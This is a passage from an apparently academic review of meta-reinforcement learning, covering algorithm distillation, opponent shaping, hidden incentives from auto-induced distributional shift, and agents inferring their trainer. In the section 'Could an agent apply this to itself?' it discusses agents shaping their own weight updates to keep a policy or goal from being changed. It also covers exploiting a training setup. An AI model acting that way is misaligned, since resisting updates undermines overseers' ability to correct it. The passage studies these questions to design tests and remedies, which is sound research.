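3. The transformer receives stretches of these histories, each several episodes long, and learns to predict every action from what came before it.
4. With its weights frozen, the transformer acts in a new task. Its input starts empty and fills up with its own actions and their results.

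The training loss over N histories is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where h is the history so far and o is the current observation. Rewards are among the inputs, but the loss doesn't favour actions that earn more of them. The transformer gets better at a new task only because it predicts what an improving learner would do next.

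The corridor shows why the transformer needs to see several episodes. Suppose the source agent at first goes left and right equally often, and its updates gradually make it favour the end where it finds the goal. If the goal is on the left in half the histories, a transformer that sees only the current episode can't predict the first step better than chance. But if it can see that the agent went left first in 14 of the last 20 episodes and found the goal there, it should put the probability of going left first slightly above 70%, because another update has probably made the agent favour left a little more. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, it goes left slightly more than 70% of the time. This raises the share of left-first episodes in its record, so its next prediction is higher again.

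The transformer first showed signs of improvement when its input covered about one episode, and its input had to cover two to four episodes for it to become nearly optimal.

The grid environments were dark rooms in which the agent knows its own position but has to find an invisible goal, or an invisible key and then a door. The transformer matched the final performance of RL² in these rooms, where RL² had trained for a billion steps. In the 3D maze, it came within 13% of RL²'s performance. Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on expert episodes alone. It mostly failed to learn in new tasks, because its training data never showed an agent that was still searching. When given a half-trained agent's episodes as input, it stayed at roughly that agent's level, while the transformer trained on full histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

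The number of tasks mattered too. With 18 or fewer key-and-door tasks, the transformer did not improve on new ones. With 37 to 151, it improved somewhat, and it did best with 1,212 and 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks.

### Improvement without the update rule

The transformer learned new tasks in far fewer steps than the algorithms it imitated. The source algorithm for the dark rooms ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and updated their shared weights using all the copies' experience. Each copy therefore improved faster than its own experience could explain, and the transformer learned from the copies' individual histories to improve at that faster rate. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect from an algorithm with a single copy by keeping only every tenth episode, so that 200 episodes covered the progress made over 2,000.

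The transformer learns how behaviour tends to change over the course of a history, whatever causes the change. It doesn't reproduce its source's update rule, because that rule depends on the source's weights, its step size and the experience of the other copies, none of which are in the record.

The change doesn't even have to come from learning. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, made artificial histories for the dark rooms with a program that was given the goal's location. They replaced all of its actions with random ones at first, then gradually reduced the proportion to zero. A transformer trained on these histories learned to find goals that were not in its training data.

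They also tried leaving some noise in until the end, so that the data never contained a good policy:

| Environment | Reward of the best policy in the data | Reward of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key and door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| 3D maze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The transformer may have continued the trend of falling noise past the point where it stopped in the data, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The transformer didn't learn to reach the door when the best policy in the key-and-door data seldom reached it and earned only 15% of the possible reward.

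Reducing the noise gradually over 2,000 episodes worked best. With 200 episodes, the data probably contained too little exploration, and with 10,000, the improvement was probably too gradual to detect within the transformer's input.

Artificial histories seem to be a poor substitute for real ones on harder problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on Minigrid, a set of grid puzzles. On one type of puzzle, a transformer trained on real histories scored 0.929 on average, and one trained on artificial histories scored 0.152. On another type, the scores were 0.911 and 0.219. Real histories evidently contain something useful that decreasing noise doesn't imitate, though these scores don't show what it is.

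Zhang and colleagues' own method labels each step of the history with the source agent's average return at that stage of training. The transformer learns to predict this return as well as the action. In a new task, it adds its predicted returns to its input, where they serve as a running estimate of how well it can expect to do. This raised the score from 0.929 to 0.945 on the first puzzle and from 0.865 to 0.902 on a larger version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels help because adaptation within the input resembles policy-gradient learning, but they call this a working interpretation, not a formal equivalence.

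Of the methods so far, this comes closest to giving an agent explicit information about a training process, but the information is about the source's training. The transformer's own weights changed in response to its prediction errors on randomly drawn stretches of history, and no history contains any trace of those changes. A transformer that modelled its sources perfectly would have learned how game-playing agents improve with reward, and could use this to improve within a trial, but it would not have learned from this that its own weights had ever changed.

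An agent trained to imitate another learner may even learn less about its own task sampler than one trained on reward. In one of Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the rewards were usually on odd-numbered slot-machine arms in training and on even-numbered arms in the test. The imitating transformer still did nearly as well as its source, a classical method called UCB, while RL² did worse. A likely reason is that UCB's formula doesn't use the training bias towards odd-numbered arms, so learning that bias doesn't help to predict UCB's choices. An agent trained on reward benefits from learning it, because favouring those arms earns more reward in training.

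### Predicting the best action instead

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the transformer has to predict. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a record D of experience in some task, together with a state s, and has to predict the best action in that state. The trainer knows the task and can supply the answer. Writing M for the task and π*_M for the best policy in it, the ideal prediction is

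$$P(a^*\mid s,D)=\sum_M P(M\mid D)\,\pi^*_M(a^*\mid s)$$

An agent that draws its actions from this distribution uses posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. In the corridor with nine-in-ten odds, it would go left in 90% of first episodes. An agent trained to imitate an informed expert, as Ortega and colleagues describe, behaves the same way.

An agent that made a new guess about the task at every step would keep changing direction in the middle of the corridor. Lee and colleagues therefore prove the equivalence for a version in which the transformer also receives its earlier states and actions from the current episode, so that it can stick to its guess. The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training data exactly. Their experiments with multi-step tasks used the simpler version, which they describe as an approximation.

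They also prove that records from two different algorithms lead to the same ideal transformer if both algorithms can produce the same range of records and neither knows anything about the task beyond the record so far. The same property let Humplik and colleagues train their belief network on old data. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats Lee and colleagues' method as a special case of imitating an expert algorithm, and also finds that the algorithm to be imitated doesn't depend on how the record arose.

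This is almost the opposite of Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer predicts a learner's next action and so has to infer how far the learner has come. A transformer that predicts the best action can do so from what happened alone, without inferring anything about the learner.

The exception is a record whose actions reveal more about the task than its outcomes do. Lee and colleagues trained a second transformer on slot-machine records that included varying amounts of expert play. Because an expert knows the best arm, its choices are evidence about the task. The transformer came to behave like a pessimistic method that discounts arms with few pulls, as we might expect if it had learned from how its data was generated that players usually pull an arm for a reason. The same could happen in Algorithm Distillation with 100 parallel copies, since each copy's actions reflect what the other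 99 discovered.

On five-armed slot machines, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer matched UCB and Thompson sampling. In a dark room, it solved new tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². Given only random experience with an average return of 1.1, it earned 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse because its training taught it to act better than the record, but not necessarily as well as possible. The transformer could also improve on its training data. Lee and colleagues trained it on records of Thompson sampling, which did not use a hidden linear structure in the arms' rewards. The transformer used it almost as well as a method that was given the structure in advance.

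### An opponent that updates between episodes

An agent can use records of other learners to copy their progress, and it can influence a learner's progress by playing against that learner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how a co-player learns, and so how it later behaves.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a player's reward depends on both choices:

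| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting always earns a player more reward in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a long game, a player can encourage cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move.

The opponent is a naive learner. After every episode, which is one long repeated game, it takes a gradient step that would have raised its reward against the other player's current policy. It doesn't consider that the other player may change. A trial lasts 100 episodes and goes like this:

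1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode.
3. The naive learner takes its gradient step, and the shaping agent chooses a policy for the next episode after seeing both players' last policies.
4. After the hundredth episode, outer training adjusts the shaping agent's weights to raise its total reward over the trial.

This is meta-reinforcement learning with an unusual task. The opponent's learning rule stays fixed during the trial, but its policy changes from episode to episode, depending on what the agent does. Credit for later rewards carries back across episode resets, so the agent can learn to give up reward now to change the opponent's next update.

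The shaping agent averaged −0.51 per round and the naive learner −2.14. Two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98. The shaping agent first played tit-for-tat, which made cooperation more rewarding, so the learner's updates moved it towards cooperation. The shaping agent then alternated between defecting and a policy that gave the learner just enough reason to keep cooperating. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by defecting in every round, but its updates were too small to keep up with the shaping agent's changes. These scores are from the better of two optimisation methods. With the other, the shaping agent averaged −0.745 and the learner −1.69.

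The shaping agent may not have a model of how its opponent learns, even though its actions depend on the opponent's current parameters and change later ones in ways that benefit the agent. Against a different opponent, which always found the best response to the coming policy, the shaping agent discovered something close to zero-determinant extortion, a known strategy that ties the two players' rewards together so that the opponent can raise its own only by raising the extorter's more. A player can follow this strategy without knowing anything about how the opponent updates. Lu and colleagues also trained their agent separately for each type of opponent, so the results don't show whether it would notice a change in the learning rule.

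In a version of the game with more complex moves, where players collect coins on a small grid, the agent saw only its opponent's behaviour but still earned 44.26 to the opponent's −24.62.

### Learning-aware agents need someone to watch

When two shaping agents play each other, they can end up cooperating. Lu and colleagues' agents averaged −1.01 against themselves, almost exactly the reward for constant cooperation. They reached this by training first against naive learners and then gradually moving on to each other. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which shapers exploit naive learners but reciprocate with each other.

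Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. Their agents are recurrent networks that remember a whole trial and see only actions, so they have to detect learning from changes in how their partner plays. Real learners also average over a batch of games before each update, which makes it harder to give credit correctly. If a learner plays 100 games at once, a single move in one game has about a hundredth of its usual influence on the update, but the updated learner then appears in all 100 games. With B parallel games, their formula therefore multiplies the gradient for an action in game b by

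$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{rest of this episode}}r^{b}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{later episodes}}r^{b'}$$

and adds up the results over all the games. Rewards before the next update count only in the game where the agent acted, and rewards after it count in every game. When they trained the same networks with Lu and colleagues' rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the agents defected.

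With the corrected rule, agents trained in a mixed group extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they had. Against naive learners alone, they rarely defected early in a trial, then exploited the learner's cooperation towards the end. In a game where two players share an orchard and a polluted river, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning.

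Without naive learners in the group, the learning-aware agents defected against each other. Their weights change only after a trial ends, so within a trial no agent could observe a partner learning. The agents had the memory and credit assignment needed to model learning, but their experience contained no information about how a defection affects a partner's later policy.

The latest of these experiments, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), trained agents on single games of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy drawn at random, again with no label to identify the opponent. The agents learned to use their memory of the game so far to work out their opponent's policy and respond to it, and they came to cooperate with each other.

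Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to adapt to each one within a game. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its adaptation. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through their weight updates.

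The agents defected if they received their opponent's policy or identity at the start, which suggests that cooperation depends on having to infer it. They also defected when trained only against another learner, but that version also omitted the initial training on games between fixed policies, so it's less clear which change caused the defection.

Each agent here learns quickly through its memory and slowly through updates to its weights. Its partner learns to exploit the fast learning, whose effects both agents can observe. The weight updates produce this strategy, but neither agent needs to represent those updates.

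### Could an agent apply this to itself?

In its structure, shaping an opponent is very close to the strategy of Hubinger and colleagues' robot, which goes to corner A so that an update won't change what it seeks. In both cases, an action now affects an update, the update affects later behaviour, and the later behaviour is what the agent cares about. The two differ in whose weights change, and this makes a great difference to what ordinary training can teach:

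| | A partner's updates | The agent's own updates |
|---|---|---|
| When they happen | Between episodes of the same trial | Usually after the trial |
| What the agent can observe | The partner's changed play, or even its parameters | Almost nothing |
| Credit for influencing them | Rewards later in the trial | None, if the effects come in later trials |

An agent's own updates are largely hidden from it, so to learn about them it would have to apply what it had learned about other agents' updates to itself. This would be easiest if its partners were copies of itself, because whatever it learned about their updates would also be true of its own. But the agent would still have to represent that it is the same kind of learner (self-location), and it can earn just as much reward from shaping a partner without doing so. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' pure groups played only against learners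 like themselves and did not even learn to shape them, so training against copies may not be enough.

An agent could benefit from knowing how its own updates work. The naive learner that averaged −2.14 would have done better by refusing to let its opponent lead it, and it could have recognised that it was being led if it had known how its gradient steps respond to reward. However, its training credits only the current episode and treats the opponent as fixed, so it does not reward the learner for acquiring that knowledge.

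Researchers could test for transfer by taking agents that have learned to shape others and putting them in long trials where their own weights change noticeably between episodes and each action is credited with rewards through the end of the trial. If these agents learned to protect a useful policy from the weight changes faster than agents without experience of shaping others, that would suggest transfer. Agents that had learned only a fixed extortion strategy would probably have no such advantage, because that strategy works without any knowledge of updates.

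## Can an agent exploit its training setup without modelling it?

An extortion strategy can profit from another learner's updates without containing any information about them. An agent might profit from its own training in the same way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies an agent whose whole policy is one number, so we can see everything it contains.

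They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction system's warnings prevent crashes, its later data will contain fewer of them, which is a welcome auto-induced shift. A less welcome one occurs when a news recommender improves its click predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If the crash-prediction system learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads, the shift isn't auto-induced, because the system didn't cause the snow.

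An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner can fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

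### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the reinforcement learning test, the agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward depends on this move and on its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Writing I for a function that is 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, the reward is

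$$r_t=I(a_{t-1}=\text{cooperate})-\tfrac12\,I(a_t=\text{cooperate})-\tfrac12$$

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives a higher discounted return than defecting when γ is above 1/2.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether developers can rely on short-sightedness as a safeguard. A learner that ignores future rewards has no reason to change its future inputs, because the change could only help it later. They set the discount factor γ to 0, which should make the agent care only about the present step. The learner passes the test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates, even though cooperation earns more in the long run.

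The agent receives no observations, so it can't see its previous move. Its one parameter determines the probability of defecting. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. With γ at 0, REINFORCE credits each action only with the reward from the same step. The previous move is already fixed at that step, so cooperating lowers the expected reward by 1/2 whatever that move was. As expected, agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

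### Selection rewards what the gradient ignores

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it does the following:

1. It scores each learner, in this case by the reward on the last of the T steps.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their parameters and settings such as the learning rate.
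3. It randomly changes the settings of all the learners, but not their parameters.

Many of the resulting agents cooperated, most often when the population was large and T was small. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and a short interval lets selection copy them more often.

Selection can favour cooperation even though the score covers only one step. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. Its expected score is then

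$$p-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12=\frac{p-1}{2}$$

because p is also the probability that it cooperated on the step before. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time has an expected score of −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time has an expected score of −0.45. The gradient compares the two moves after a given past, while selection compares learners whose pasts also differ.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, selection after every step and no gradient updates. At first all five cooperate, and then learner A switches to defecting. They follow the example for two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. If we apply the same rules for longer, the defectors die out:

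| Step | Learner A | Learner B | The other three | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies A onto B |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies B onto A |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A again |
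| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto B |

A defector gains only on its first defection. After that, its own last move counts against it.

Selection can also favour cooperation because it operates over a longer period than the gradient. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the parameter to raise the total reward over T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Each cooperative move lowers the reward by 1/2, and all but the last of the T moves also add 1 within the interval. Always cooperating therefore changes the total by T/2 − 1 compared with always defecting, which is a loss of 1/2 when T = 1 and a gain of 4 when T = 10.

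### Cooperation from stale estimates

The other control experiment used no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ at 0, each estimate was the average reward the learner had received immediately after that action. The learner chose an action at random on 10% of steps, so it took its preferred action on 95% of steps.

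If both previous moves were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner usually repeats its last move, so most defections follow defections and bring −1/2, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and bring 0. The two estimates can therefore end up close together.

Suppose the learner prefers to cooperate. Its occasional defections usually earn 1/2, so defecting starts to look better and the learner switches. Most defections now follow other defections, so the estimate for defecting falls. The estimate for cooperating falls more slowly because the learner seldom cooperates, so cooperating can still look good enough for the learner to switch back.

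In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues first present, the learner cooperated on about 80–90% of steps, and both estimates were close together. Their appendix considerably weakens this result. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, only ten learners mostly cooperated. All the learners also started with an artificial memory of being punished for defecting and a previous move of "cooperate". Without this kind of start, they always learned to defect. Where cooperation took hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it would last forever.

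A later theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022), shows a closely related effect between two separate Q-learners. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, they can fall into cycles of joint cooperation and joint defection, although neither considers the future or intends to collude. The paper calls this spontaneous coupling. It depends on each learner updating its estimate of an action more slowly when it seldom takes that action. Algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to defect.

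The theory predicts more cooperation when learners explore less, but *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports the opposite for many versions of the game. When the exploration rate fell from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation became rarer in games where the benefit of cooperating was relatively small. For learners that remember the last round, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that cooperation is likely when exploration and learning steps are both small. Whether a short-sighted learner cooperates therefore depends on details of the algorithm that its developers might consider unimportant.

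### A policy with nowhere to put a model

The agent that cooperates after population-based training has one parameter and no inputs. It can't represent its previous move, the other learners or the selection step, and it doesn't calculate that cooperating now will bring more reward later. Learners that cooperate score higher overall, and the selection procedure copies the learners with higher scores. The Q-learner has only a little more: two running averages and the counts needed to update them.

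On the five-grade scale, the agent reaches as-if behaviour. Its parameter also carries information in a weak sense, since an observer who saw many such parameters could probably guess which ones came from training with frequent selection. But the agent fails the middle standard. If we froze its parameter and changed the rule so that cooperation benefited a different learner, the agent would keep giving up 1/2 per step for a benefit it no longer received, and it would have no way to detect the change.

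An agent that exploits its training setup doesn't necessarily have a model of it, because the incentive to exploit it comes from the setup itself. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives help to predict a system's behaviour without a full understanding of its internal workings. For the same reason, behaviour that an incentive predicts is weak evidence about those workings.

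### Readers who become easier to predict

In Krueger and colleagues' second unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers. Each has an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. The first number varies a lot in one hidden state and is always zero in the other, which makes that state easy to predict. If the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the next step will be in the easy state.

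A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error and removes the variance of the first number from the next squared error. It therefore reduces the total error whenever that variance is more than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent kept the predictions near zero, while learners under population-based training often accepted the larger present error to reduce the next one. This learner is also very simple, since its only parameters are the two predictions.

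The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network chose the top article for each visitor and learned to predict clicks. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the network showed them, and were more likely to return if the top article interested them, so both the readership and its tastes could shift. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in parallel, with and without selecting for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

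With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. A single type of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

Better recommenders might cause more drift simply because they show readers what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, selection was associated with more drift than training without it, and below that with less. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The simulation has drift built in, and they describe it as a very crude picture of reality, so the experiment shows that selection can increase drift but not how large the effect would be on a real news site.

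### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates in the dilemma still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so cooperating now also helps a rival.

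This reduced the behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on drift under population-based training. The copies of the simulation start with the same readers, but the readers in each copy change in response to the recommendations made there, so a recommender that moves between copies keeps meeting readers with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues concluded that context swapping doesn't suit this environment.

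Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and some changes, such as ten recommendations per step. Context swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests drifted less. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and the interests eventually drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues also explain that the method generally weakens the incentive rather than removing it, because each learner eventually returns to copies it has already influenced, where it can benefit from its earlier actions.

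To compare recommenders during selection, they instead scored each one as if readers' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had changed in response to random recommendations. A recommender then gained nothing in the ranking by changing its readers' tastes. This reduced drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

Some drift remained, but even completely random recommendations caused a little, because readers always become more interested in what they see. Drift alone is therefore not evidence that a recommender is exploiting anything, and the useful comparison is between training with and without the incentive.

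Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it, however the agent is implemented. This definition is practical for someone designing a training setup. But a policy with a single parameter could meet it, so meeting it doesn't show that an agent represents what it influences.

### Trying the test on language models

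In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the original researchers proposes giving the dilemma to language models to check whether they are consequence-blind, meaning that they don't pursue incentives to influence their environment. Models trained to predict text seem likely to be consequence-blind. The proposal includes no results.

The dilemma was designed to evaluate learning algorithms, so a language model that has finished its main training needs some way to learn the goal. A tester could describe the goal in a prompt, but the model's answer might then depend on the wording. The researcher would prefer to fine-tune the model on the dilemma, using reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated, the researcher would regard this as fairly strong evidence that it was malign.

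A commenter objects that the model might only be imitating far-sighted agents from its training text, and that we may not be able to tell whether it is far-sighted itself. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, where direct imitation is less likely to help. A capable model might also recognise the dilemma, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

Another reason for caution is that some Q-learners in the earlier experiments cooperated with nothing inside them that could be malign. A tester would therefore need to run the same fine-tuning algorithm on a one-parameter policy for comparison. Fine-tuning may also have little effect simply because the model cooperates almost every time at first, and so seldom experiences the higher reward for defecting.

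### Agents with a legitimate reason to invest

An agent with memory that cooperated in this dilemma might be doing what its training rewards. Krueger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally encourages an agent to improve its future inputs, and meta-reinforcement learning extends this across episodes. Suppose each round is an episode and each trial has ten rounds, with a random previous move at the start and no discounting. The expected total is −4.5 for always defecting, −0.5 for always cooperating, and 0 for cooperating nine times and then defecting in the last round. Outer training therefore directly rewards cooperation in the first nine rounds, so those moves are not evidence of a hidden incentive.

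The unit test would still apply at the boundary between trials. Suppose the last move of each trial counts as the previous move for the first round of the next. Over many trials, always cooperating averages 0 per trial, and defecting only in the last round averages −0.5. Credit for an action stops at the end of the trial, which is also where Carlsmith's episode ends, so the gradient favours defecting in the last round. If population-based training produced agents that cooperated in that round, selection would have revealed an incentive that the gradient does not reflect.

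An agent that cooperates across trials would give up reward in one trial to improve a later one, even though it carries no memory between them. This behavior could be a simple habit stored in its weights, like failing hard tasks when that leads a curriculum to assign easier ones. Cooperation across trials would therefore not show that the agent had a model of selection or knew another trial was coming.

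Engineers also apply outer selection when they adjust training settings and keep the versions that work best, according to *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how an AI system might come to care about what happens after its training episode. This selection is probably much weaker than formal methods like population-based training, with fewer candidates to choose from, and the post leaves open whether it is strong enough to have the same effect.

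Commenters on the post disagree about what selection would produce. One expects a collection of behaviours that brought reward in the past. Another replies that an agent that plans with a model can adapt to a change before experiencing its consequences, so selection should favour planners wherever planning helps. Both could be right about different environments. In the original dilemma, a planner has no advantage over a fixed tendency to cooperate, because the best long-run policy never changes.

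Memory makes it possible to build environments where an agent with only a fixed habit would behave differently from one that uses information about how its trials work. A trainer could vary the number of rounds in each trial and tell the agent how many remain. In some trials, a signal could indicate that cooperating no longer affects the next reward. An agent with only a fixed habit would cooperate at the wrong times. Correct responses to new combinations of these signals would show that an agent was using information about its trials, which neither its cooperation nor its total reward could show.

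## When does inferring the task become modelling the trainer?

An agent that responds correctly to signals about its trials might be modelling its trainer, or it might be treating those signals as another feature of the task. Let θ be the current task and φ the trainer's rule for choosing tasks or giving feedback. In the corridor, θ is the side the goal is on, and φ could be the nine-in-ten odds or a rule that reacts to the agent, such as moving the goal after every success.

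Suppose the task can change between the episodes of a trial, but the trainer picks φ at the start of the trial and sticks to it. If hₖ is the agent's experience in episode k, its belief about the trainer's rule should change according to

$$P(\phi\mid h_{1:k})\propto P(\phi\mid h_{1:k-1})\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\phi,h_{1:k-1})\,P(h_k\mid\theta,\phi)$$

and its expectation for the next task should average over the possible rules:

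$$P(\theta_{k+1}\mid h_{1:k})=\sum_\phi P(\phi\mid h_{1:k})\,P(\theta_{k+1}\mid\phi,h_{1:k})$$

If every trial in training has the same rule, the second sum has only one term. That term is a fixed function of the agent's history, so training can build it into the weights, and the agent gains nothing by tracking φ. For example, Ortega and colleagues suggest that a trainer could make an agent sensitive to risk by changing the odds of the tasks in response to its performance. If the trainer always did this, the agent could learn to be cautious without representing a trainer that reacts to it.

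Inferring φ helps the agent only if φ varies between trials and the best action depends on which rule is in force.

### Two trainers and one game

In each episode of a simple game, a goal is on the left or the right, and the agent bets on a side and then sees where the goal was. A random trainer picks the goal's side by coin toss in every episode. A contrary trainer switches the goal's side after the agent bets correctly and keeps it the same after the agent bets wrongly. Each trial has one of these trainers, with equal probability, and the agent isn't told which.

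Under the contrary trainer, the goal is always on the side that the agent did not bet on last time. If the agent lost, the goal was on the other side and stays there. If it won, the goal moves to the other side. An agent that changes sides every time therefore always wins against the contrary trainer after its first bet, and wins half the time against the random one. Each goal that appears where the contrary trainer would put it doubles the odds in favour of that trainer:

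| Consistent goals so far | Probability of the contrary trainer | Chance that changing sides wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.90 |

One goal on the side the agent has just bet on rules out the contrary trainer completely.

As it stands, though, the game doesn't require the agent to infer anything. Changing sides is the best policy against the contrary trainer and as good as any other against the random one, so an agent that always alternates earns the maximum reward. The trainer's rule affects how much the agent earns but not which policy is best.

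Giving the agent one extra choice fixes this. After naming a side, it can either play for a reward of 1 or take a guaranteed 0.8. It sees the goal either way, and the contrary trainer reacts to the named side whether or not the agent played. The best agent takes the 0.8 in the first two episodes, when its chances of winning are 0.5 and 0.75. If the second goal is consistent with the contrary trainer, its chance of winning rises to 0.83 and it starts to play. After any inconsistent goal, it takes the 0.8 for the rest of the trial. An agent that behaves like this is tracking how its own behaviour affects what it is given, which no fixed probability of left or right could capture.

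With two sides, the agent could represent the contrary rule as "the goal avoids my last choice", without tracking whether it won or lost. Adding a third location would show whether it tracks its results. The goal would stay where it was after a failure and move to either of the other two places after a success. After every failure, an agent that expected the goal only to avoid its last choice would have to guess between two places, while one that tracked its results would know where to go.

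### One task is one piece of evidence about the trainer

Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, studied a case where φ is a distribution over slot machines and doesn't react to the agent. Their example has two arms and two possible distributions. Under one of them the first arm is usually better, and under the other the second arm is. Their algorithm works as follows:

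1. It starts with a probability for each possible distribution.
2. At the start of each task, it draws one distribution at random according to these probabilities.
3. It plays the task by Thompson sampling, with the drawn distribution as its prior.
4. It updates the probabilities using everything that happened in the task, and moves on to the next.

In simulations, the algorithm quickly adapted to the unknown distribution and lost about as much reward as Thompson sampling given the correct distribution. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) proposes a similar method and reports that it still works well when its initial assumptions about the possible distributions are somewhat wrong. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planning method that likewise keeps a joint belief over the current state and the version of the environment the agent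 is in.

The mathematics of the Gaussian case shows why an agent needs a long memory to learn about its trainer. Suppose the average rewards of an arm vary between tasks with variance σ₀², individual rewards vary with variance σ², and the agent wants to know the arm's average over all tasks. After T pulls of the arm in one task, the precision of its estimate (one divided by the variance) goes up by

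$$\frac{T}{T\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}$$

If both variances are 1, a single pull in one task adds 0.5, a hundred pulls add 0.99, and the total can never exceed 1. One pull in each of two tasks adds as much as unlimited pulls in one, because each task is a single draw from the trainer's distribution. A standard meta-reinforcement learner starts every task with a blank memory, so it never has more than one draw to learn from.

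### What a trainer's silence means

When the trainer is a person, φ includes how that person gives feedback. If a dog trainer rewards correct behaviour with treats and otherwise does nothing, silence means the dog made a mistake, whereas if the trainer only scolds, silence means the dog behaved correctly. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built learning programs that take this difference into account.

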